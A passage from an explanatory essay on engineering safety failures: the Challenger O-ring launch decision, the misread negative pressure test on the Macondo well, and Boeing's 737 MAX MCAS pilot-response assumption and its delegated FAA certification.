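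Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president present, said they needed to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. They relied on the factor of three and on the secondary ring being in position if the primary failed. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

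Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its motors were ready, but that night it was trying to prove that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. This reversed the burden of proof in a readiness review, so that uncertainty about the cold, which should have been a reason not to fly, counted in favour of flying.

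Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, read out the new recommendation and faxed a signed copy. His formal certificate of flight readiness, dated 9 January, had not mentioned the O-rings. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. He and Mulloy then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the dispute. Mulloy thought the dispute was a matter for his level and had been settled. The launch director said afterwards that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the 53-degree recommendation. The Rogers Commission noted, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had invited a safety or quality engineer to the call.

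### The flights without damage

The argument about temperature had rested largely on two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, both with soot. If the participants had looked at every flight with heat damage to a field-joint ring, they would have seen seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. That list also leaves out the flights without such damage. According to the textbook chapter *Case study*, the engineers excluded those flights because they thought the flights contained no information about temperature.

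All four flights at 63°F or below had booster joint damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. (The boosters from one of those 20 were lost at sea, so the condition of their rings is unknown.) If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 23 with known results, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. The harsher leak check could instead explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after its introduction. But among the 15 flights that had the harsher check, six had damage, including the four coldest, and the same calculation gives 1 in 91. Both figures slightly exaggerate the evidence, because the flights were grouped after the results were known.

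In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a proper analysis of the 23 flights using logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of damage at each temperature *T* by fitting the curve log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*. Flights without damage help to fit the curve because they suggest that *p* was probably low at their temperatures. If every flight in the data has damage, the slope *b* cannot be estimated because there are no undamaged flights for comparison. The statisticians fitted one model to whether a flight had any damage and another to how many of its six primary field-joint rings were damaged. Both gave strong evidence of a temperature effect.

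Damage to one ring would not by itself destroy the shuttle, because gas still had to get past the backup. A risk analysis estimated at least a 13 per cent probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent. The analysis expressed the uncertainty in the 31°F estimate as a distribution, with a mean of at least 16 per cent and a median of at least 13.

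These estimates extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest launch, so the uncertainty is large. Jackson, in a student project that refitted the same data, estimated a 72 per cent chance of damage to each ring at 36°F, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 97 per cent. Even 13 per cent is high for a part that was never meant to be damaged. If the true chance was 13 per cent, though, Challenger would probably have survived, and NASA would have added a successful launch at 31°F to its experience base.

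NASA was reluctant to do this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quoted Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

### Did the managers break the rules or follow them?

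The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre, summarises the Commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. As with Perkin-Elmer, the phrase covers both recklessness and carelessness. Many readers took the harsher meaning, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

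The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the case as an example of misconduct. She picked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, reported that the actions had been "completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver, for instance, was itself a formal procedure. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* she argued that an organisation's circumstances can make deviance "normal and acceptable" to the people inside it. If so, threatening to punish them does little good, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. A group finds a departure from what it expected, judges it tolerable and survives, then treats it as normal and judges the next departure against it.

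The years before 1986 fit this description well. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself, which suggests he was not trying to conceal a hazard. Thiokol's engineers also accepted the damage for years. Boisjoly told the Commission that the backup ring's early sealing had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought that briefing was enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but headquarters let flights continue.

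The best evidence for the other side is that some people no longer regarded the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the problem went unsolved. By the end of that year Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, was telling colleagues that the company should ship no more motors. Some actions also broke the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston, but according to the Commission it had not done so. Aldrich testified that he was also supposed to be told about critical problems.

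The role of schedule pressure is harder to judge. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, while Boisjoly thought the managers were under a lot of pressure. This explanation also overlaps with normalisation, since Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* includes production pressures among the causes of normalisation in Vaughan's account. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that she blamed the dispersal of knowledge among separate parts of the organisation, which would help explain why so little reached the top.

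Vaughan's account seems the better explanation of why the joint was still in use in January 1986. It is less convincing about the final evening, when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' unanimous advice against launching. Years of accepted damage made that decision easier but not inevitable. Hardy had already said that he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. If Kilminster had repeated his recommendation against launching when he came back on the line, the launch would probably have been postponed.

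## The Macondo oil well: a pressure test declared passed with a failing reading on the gauge

On the evening of 20 April 2010, people on board the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether a newly cemented oil well would leak. A gauge that should have stayed at zero showed 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). They tested again through a different pipe, saw nothing come out, and at about 7:55 p.m. accepted the well as sound. Thiokol's engineers had told their managers not to launch, but no surviving account has anyone on the rig calling a failed test a failure. Less than two hours after the well was accepted, gas from it reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil and gas flowed from the well for 87 days.

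BP operated the Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew. BP's representatives on the rig, the well site leaders, were Bob Kaluza by day and Don Vidrine by night. The fullest account of what the well site leaders and crew did is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), which lawyers under Fred Bartlit wrote for a presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP had already published its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010). Both reports conclude that the test showed a leak. Who said what is less certain, because the Transocean men most involved died and Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to Bartlit's team, which had to rely partly on notes BP's investigators had taken.

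### What a negative pressure test simulates

Drillers keep a well full of a heavy liquid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. Once the hole is finished, they line it with steel pipe and pump cement to the bottom to seal off the rock. The Deepwater Horizon was then due to leave, and another rig would come later to start production. Before leaving, the crew had to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level, which included the riser (the wide pipe between the rig and the seabed) and about the top 3,300 feet of the well.

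A column of liquid exerts a pressure, in psi, of about 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. Macondo's mud weighed 14.17 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so replacing 8,367 feet of mud with seawater would remove 0.052 × (14.17 − 8.6) × 8,367, or roughly 2,400 psi. The seawater and remaining mud would then exert too little pressure to hold back the oil and gas without the cement.

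A negative pressure test creates the same conditions for a short time, while the crew can still shut the well. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud up past the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. They close a rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe, so the mud above it no longer presses on the well. Then they open the drill pipe at the top, let any leftover pressure bleed off to zero, and shut it again. The gauge stays at zero if the well is sealed and climbs if fluid is leaking in. If the crew leaves the pipe open instead, a leak shows up as flow from the pipe.

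Only this test could check the cement at the bottom of the well. That morning the crew had raised the pressure inside the well to 2,700 psi and it had held, but a plug kept that pressure from reaching the cement below.

### The pressure keeps coming back

These are the main readings from the drill pipe. Most come from the National Commission, and BP's differ slightly in places.

| Time (p.m.) | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure (psi) |
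|---|---|---|
| 4:53 | Closed the rubber ring | 2,325, about 700 more than it should have been |
| 4:58 | Bled the drill pipe and shut it | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 | Bled it again | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
| 5:53 | Bled the well through the kill line | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |
| 7:15 to 7:45 | Watched the open kill line | Stayed at 1,400 |
| 7:55 | Accepted the test | Still 1,400 |

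The first return of pressure had an innocent explanation. At about 5:10 the crew noticed that the liquid in the riser was dropping and used a flashlight to see how much had gone. Heavy liquid was leaking past the rubber ring into the well. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's senior manager on the rig, had the crew tighten the ring, and the level held steady.

Once the leak was fixed, that explanation no longer applied. When the crew next bled off the pressure, about 15 barrels of seawater came out of the drill pipe, compared with the three to five that a sealed well would have released. BP calculated that oil and gas probably first entered the well during this bleed. The pressure then climbed to 773 psi and would probably have gone higher if the crew had not started bleeding it again.

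Shortly before six, Kaluza told the crew to use the kill line, a separate pipe about three inches wide that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. He reportedly said, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." Witnesses remembered between three and 15 barrels coming out, and one said the line was still flowing when the crew shut it. Over about the next half-hour, the pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 psi. Later analysis showed that this was roughly the pressure the reservoir would have produced with no cement at the bottom of the well.

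This reading worried people on the rig. Vidrine, who was taking over from Kaluza, insisted on a new test on the kill line because BP's permit from the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), specified that line. The National Commission doubted that this was his only reason, since BP's team had already departed from the permit in other ways. It thought he was also uneasy about the drill pipe. The crew made sure the kill line was full and opened it. Less than a barrel came out and nothing flowed for the next 30 minutes, which on its own would have been a pass.

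### The "bladder effect"

According to Kaluza, Vidrine and a BP trainee, Lee Lambert, Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher who supervised the drilling crew, offered an explanation for the 1,400 psi. He said that the heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the well below. He called this the "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. The driller, Dewey Revette, apparently said he had seen it before too.

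Every industry expert Bartlit's team consulted said no such effect exists. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that the industry does use the term, but for something unrelated to what happened on the rig. Even if the ring had passed on some pressure, bleeding the lines would have released it. The theory also could not explain why the two gauges disagreed, because the kill line opened into the well below the ring too and should have been under the same pressure.

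Lambert asked about the theory and accepted Anderson's answer, but agreed after the blowout that it made no sense. Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that, by his account, the crew found it funny. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real.

All three witnesses worked for BP, and they attributed the mistake to men who could no longer answer. Transocean has challenged their accounts. But the accounts are consistent, and Kaluza kept defending the theory when it could only embarrass him. Within a week of the blowout he emailed it to senior BP engineers. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011) reports that BP's vice-president for drilling and completions replied with only a long string of question marks. Kaluza seems to have honestly believed that the well had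 passed.

The vice-president had toured the drill shack, the crew's control room, during the test with other visiting BP and Transocean executives. One of them, Daun Winslow of Transocean, could see that the crew was confused and asked Harrell and another senior man to stay and help. Harrell's order to tighten the ring fixed the leak, which may have made the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

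### Two straws in one glass

The drill pipe and the kill line led into the same well, so the pressure in both should have been the same. The National Commission compares them to two straws in one glass of water. The two pressures had differed from the start. Just before five o'clock, the crew brought both to about 1,250 psi and opened the valve between the kill line and the well. The pressure in the drill pipe jumped to about 1,400 psi, and the pressure in the kill line fell to 645 psi.

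The most likely reason is the spacer, a liquid that the crew pumped between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. BP had two leftover batches of thick material on the rig, made for plugging cracks in the rock. BP would have had to pay to dispose of them onshore as hazardous waste, but an exemption allowed it to dump them at sea once they had been through the well. BP therefore used them as spacer, about 450 barrels when 200 is usually enough. Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested such a mixture for this purpose. Its supplier, M-I SWACO, had warned that it could set in narrow openings, although BP cites testimony that M-I SWACO also recommended it as suitable.

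When the ring leaked, about 50 barrels of this liquid ended up below it, near the mouth of the kill line, and may have clogged the line. BP's report is cautious about this explanation because engineers saw no blockage at the cut when they cut the kill line in May 2010. Somebody may instead have left a valve closed, or ice-like gas hydrates may have formed in the line. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council suggest that the weight of the dense spacer may have balanced the pressure. But by the same formula as before, for weight alone to offset 1,400 psi, spacer at 16 pounds per gallon would have had to replace seawater over about 3,600 feet of the path to the kill line gauge.

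None of these explanations supports passing the well. A blocked pipe shows no flow whether the well leaks or not, so the lack of flow from the kill line was weak evidence that the cement was holding. A blockage in the kill line also could not have put 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. If one of the two readings had to be discarded, it should have been the zero on the kill line. When Perkin-Elmer's engineers dismissed two sound optical instruments, they could at least argue that the one they trusted was more precise, but the Macondo investigations record no such argument for the kill line.

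The leaking ring was a good reason to restart the test from the beginning. The crew could have opened the ring, pumped in more seawater until the spacer was well above the blowout preventer, and tested again, though this would have taken more time. Instead, they changed to the kill line, which left the spacer where it was and gave them a second reading to choose from.

### What nobody had written down

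Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test. The final instructions from M-I SWACO's engineer listed the amounts of spacer and seawater to pump, but included little about the test itself beyond an instruction to conduct it. BP's managers said afterwards that this should have been enough because the crew knew what to do. But on the day of the test, Kaluza and a BP engineer had both asked the M-I SWACO engineer how the crew usually did it. Kaluza also left the test out of his briefing to the crew until Harrell told him to include it.

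Nobody had calculated how much liquid should come out when the crew bled the pressure, though the sum was simple, so 15 barrels did not look obviously wrong. There was also no written acceptance criterion. Vidrine, Kaluza and the BP engineer all described a pass in terms of "flow or no-flow", which leaves out pressure. By that standard the kill line passed, and the 1,400 psi on the other gauge needed explaining but did not count as a failure. A rule requiring both gauges to stay at zero for 30 minutes would have settled the question without anyone having to decide whether the bladder effect was real.

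There was also no plan for a failed test or for two readings that disagreed. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," Kaluza said. An earlier version of BP's plan included a second negative pressure test, which might have given the crew another chance, but Bartlit Beck report that BP dropped it from the final version.

BP did not require its well site leaders to consult engineers ashore about the result. Transocean's handbook required its crew to satisfy a "manager" that the barriers had been properly tested, but did not make clear who that was. BP's team leader in Houston later said he would have expected a call, given those readings. Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer, spoke to Vidrine by telephone shortly before nine, with the well's data on his screen. Vidrine told him that problems with the test had been resolved, and there is no sign that they discussed the test further.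 The well began to flow at about the same time, according to BP's modelling.

In April 2010 MMS neither required operators to do a negative pressure test nor specified how to do one. It did set a limit for the morning's test, in which the pressure could fall by no more than 10 per cent in 30 minutes. Federal rules adopted after the blowout made the negative test compulsory for wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed. The operator must submit its procedure and its criteria for success to the regulator for approval. If pressure builds up or liquid flows, the operator must investigate immediately, and if the test failed, it needs the regulator's approval before testing again. Under these rules Vidrine would have had to explain the pressure on the drill pipe before moving on to the kill line, though he could still have misread the gauge.

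### Dividing the blame

BP's report treats the misreading as a joint mistake by Transocean's crew and BP's well site leaders. BP admits that its guidelines lacked detailed steps and criteria, and says this made the test depend more on the competence of the leaders on the rig. The National Commission also thinks the group decided together, with Transocean's men arguing for the bladder effect and BP's eventually agreeing. But it points out that the well site leader makes the final decision by industry practice, and it blames the companies' managers for leaving people on the rig without procedures or training. It suspects that the long search for agreement obscured who was supposed to decide.

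Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen, not engineers, and could not be expected to interpret such complicated results. Bartlit's team found this hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the same crew could spot oil and gas entering a well during drilling, which is much like what they have to do in the test. The team's objection seems fair, though Transocean also acknowledged that it had never trained the crew in the test.

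The Commission left legal responsibility to the courts. In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, assigned 67 per cent of the fault for the blowout to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton, which had supplied and pumped the cement. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two companies negligent. His percentages cover everything that went wrong at Macondo, so they do not show how he would have divided blame for the pressure test alone.

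## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption kept after a simulator test contradicted it

Unlike the crew at Macondo, who had no written criterion for passing their pressure test, Boeing's engineers had a figure to work with when they assessed new flight-control software for the 737 MAX airliner. They assumed that a pilot would respond to a misfire in about four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft in March 2017.

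Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the software, which repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of Boeing's internal documents. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and were harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but their main points rest on Boeing's own emails and records. The FAA had already commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international inquiry by specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, which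 produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

### Company employees with the regulator's authority

A US manufacturer must show that its aircraft complies with the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate that finding, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint delegates individually. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA.

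In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. Under this scheme the FAA authorised the company as a whole, and a company with Boeing's experience then appointed the individual representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing chose, paid and supervised them. They usually communicated with the FAA through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly because the agency's experts had been receiving so many enquiries. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this restriction kept them from raising concerns freely.

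The FAA office in Seattle that oversaw the representatives had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both the old and new schemes told the Seattle Times that delegates under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide matters as the FAA would. The engineer believed that the new scheme lacked this check.

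There is a reasonable case for delegation. A manufacturer's specialists know the product better than any regulator can, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the scheme was in use. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep the novel or safety-critical ones, but it depended heavily on Boeing to tell it which ones those were.

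### Software that read one sensor

The first 737 dates from 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without any command from the pilot. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

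In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design anyway.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the power that moved the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to use the switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the switches. On the next flight, which crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The earlier flight is evidence that a crew could survive the failure, and that two qualified pilots might need help to recognise it.

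### More than ten seconds

The earliest record of the simulator result is an email that a Boeing engineer sent to two test pilots on 1 November 2012, with the subject "MCAS Hazard Assessment". The House committee reports that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic".

Boeing's documents support a narrower reading. The committee explains in a footnote that Boeing examined how pilots reacted to such an activation in its hazard assessments, and determined that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. On that wording, ten seconds is the delay that makes the failure unrecoverable, not the time a pilot needs to react.

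If the pilot was responding as quickly as possible, the four-second assumption was already false for a Boeing pilot taking part in a test. If the engineers were instead exploring what would happen when a pilot was slow, the result shows that the aircraft's safety depended on pilots responding quickly, but not how often they would fail to do so. In either case, the obvious next step was to measure how long ordinary airline pilots took to respond when the failure surprised them.

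One test could not establish a typical response time, but even an average of four seconds would have given little assurance of safety. If one crew in ten responded too slowly, the chance that at least one of *n* malfunctions would happen to such a crew is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65 per cent for ten malfunctions. A large fleet flying for decades will have sensor failures, so safety depends more on the slowest crews than on the average one.

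Boeing recorded the simulator test result in six successive versions of its internal requirements document for MCAS, the first dated July 2015 and the last June 2018. The same document required that MCAS not interfere with the pilot's flying or hinder recovery from a dive, but it did both on both accident flights.

### A stronger system, the same assumption

Flight tests had shown a problem with how the MAX behaved close to a stall, and Boeing needed to fix it to meet the certification rules. In March 2016 the programme's two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed.

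Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. One version of the document containing the simulator result is dated 30 March 2016, the same date as the summary of a meeting about the stall problem.

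The 2012 test used an earlier version of MCAS. Its bad result was a reason to examine the later version, which had more authority, more closely, but Boeing did not repeat its analyses of what would happen if one or several components failed. Boeing acknowledged this to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash. It also acknowledged that before certification it had not used a simulator to test the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS, or the effect on pilots of all the resulting warnings. Boeing had therefore never tested the four-second assumption under the conditions in which the Lion Air crew had to act.

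Another warning came from a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser so that it flies steadily). An authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing reviewed repeated activation, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who kept countering MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is broadly what happened on both accident flights.

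### What the FAA was told

Boeing told the regulator that MCAS existed. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, had named it, and had called it "new". The committee's staff agreed that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but objected to how Boeing had described it.

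In 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing feature of the 737. An authorised representative, who acted for the FAA, agreed. In its letter, Boeing said the employees had decided to keep the name MCAS, but left out what they had decided to tell outsiders. MCAS is technically part of the Speed Trim system, so the description was accurate, but it also made MCAS sound familiar and gave the FAA less reason to examine it closely.

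The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification documents would not have shown FAA specialists how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that the documents also did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The reviewers believed that with full details the FAA would probably have asked for a formal study of this new use of the stabiliser, and that such a study would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

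Test pilots in the FAA's Seattle certification office knew about the 2016 redesign and took part in flights it affected, but they did not tell their colleagues. Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA group that set training requirements to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group did not know about the redesign, and it agreed. The committee could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had delegated the certification of MCAS back to the company and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

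The simulator result apparently reached nobody at the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing any of the six documents and had not been required to share them. At least four authorised representatives knew the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them passed it on. The committee accepted that not every such failure to report broke the FAA's rules. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had at least given a reason for disregarding their contrary readings, whereas Boeing kept its result on file without changing the assumption or what it sent to the FAA.

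The same thing happened with a cockpit alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a manual it gave Lion Air a year later still described the alert as working. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft should have had a working one.

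Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid questions about pilots' reactions. It wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA had required that training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft under their contract, and Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191. A pilot's slow response in a simulator was a reason to require more training. This does not prove that anyone set the result aside for the money, and whoever set it aside may just have trusted the usual figure.

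### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Of the respondents, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee, which in one place makes the stronger claim that the 39 per cent had "experienced" undue pressure. Leverkuhn and Teal knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

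*Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max* (Insurance Journal, 2019) reports that the international reviewers also found signs of undue pressure. A year before the survey, Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases. The FAA's investigations had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. Under the settlement, the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation scheme had to stop advocating for Boeing.

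The survey does not explain why the four representatives kept quiet about the simulator test. It covered people across Boeing's airliner business, and nothing links those four to the 39 per cent, so they may have felt no pressure. No rule obliged them to report the result, and the committee thought representatives had taken too narrow a view of what compliance required. Protecting them from their managers would not by itself have fixed either problem.

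FAA staff also reported outside pressure. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the agency's aircraft certification service thought it interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

### The defence of four seconds

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, which assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within that time. Manufacturers need a common figure because otherwise each could choose whatever reaction time suited its design. An unfinished FAA review, begun in January 2019, found that Boeing had complied with all the certification requirements. It also implied that both the FAA's and Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification,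 Report Finds*.

On this view, Boeing's engineers did what the regulator expected. They used an accepted figure, and no rule required them to report the one simulator result that differed from it. But general guidance is a substitute for evidence about a particular system, so once Boeing had evidence about MCAS, it needed a reason to prefer the general figure. The inquiries do not record one. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

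The defence is stronger against the charge that Boeing broke the certification rules than against the charge that it certified an unsafe aircraft. The House committee's staff thought the aircraft's formal compliance made matters worse, because it meant the rules were defective.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts calculated that without a change to MCAS the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding them. It grounded them three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

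### Did Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft?

The published figures for the share of the 737 MAX that Boeing certified itself are lower than the 96 per cent critics often cite. That number appears to come from a July 2019 New York Times investigation, which attributed it to an FAA official. It referred to the share of its own work that Boeing was certifying by 2018, a year after the FAA approved the first MAX.

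| What the figure counts | Share delegated |
|---|---|
| MAX certification tasks, 2013 | 28 of 87 (32 per cent) |
| MAX certification tasks, November 2016 | 79 of 91 (87 per cent) |
| Certification activities of four US manufacturers, 2018 | About 94 per cent |
| Boeing's own certification work, by 2018 | 96 per cent, according to an FAA official |

The first three rows come from the transport department's inspector general, whom the House committee cites. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share for the MAX slightly higher, at about 40 per cent of certification plans. So 87 per cent is the best available figure near the end of the MAX's certification.

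The figures of 87 and 96 per cent count a routine task the same as a critical one, so they don't measure how much of the aircraft's safety Boeing judged for itself. The FAA could safely delegate nine tasks in ten if it kept the critical one. At first it kept responsibility for the safety documents covering MCAS, but it then delegated them to Boeing, which was a more serious mistake than either percentage suggests.

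### The law, the prosecution and Boeing's authority since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company like Boeing selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and the company may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the decision on whether that feature complies. Had that rule existed in 2016, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

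The Act also set up an expert panel to examine how manufacturers used their delegated authority. Its February 2024 report on Boeing described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which the panel thought had made interference less likely. But the Act had left Boeing as the representatives' employer, and the panel still saw room for retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

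The criminal case against Boeing concerned the deception of the FAA's training group about MCAS, a narrower matter than the simulator test, and no court ever tried the company over the ten-second result. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in exchange for a deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that followed. In November 2025 he dismissed the case at the department's request, under a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, although he criticised the agreement for not holding Boeing sufficiently to account.

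The FAA never fully withdrew Boeing's delegated authority, and in May 2025 renewed it for three years. It did take back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, first for the MAX in 2019 and then for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, with each issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Inspectors checking for this in 2018 would have passed MCAS, because its reliance on one sensor was part of the approved design.

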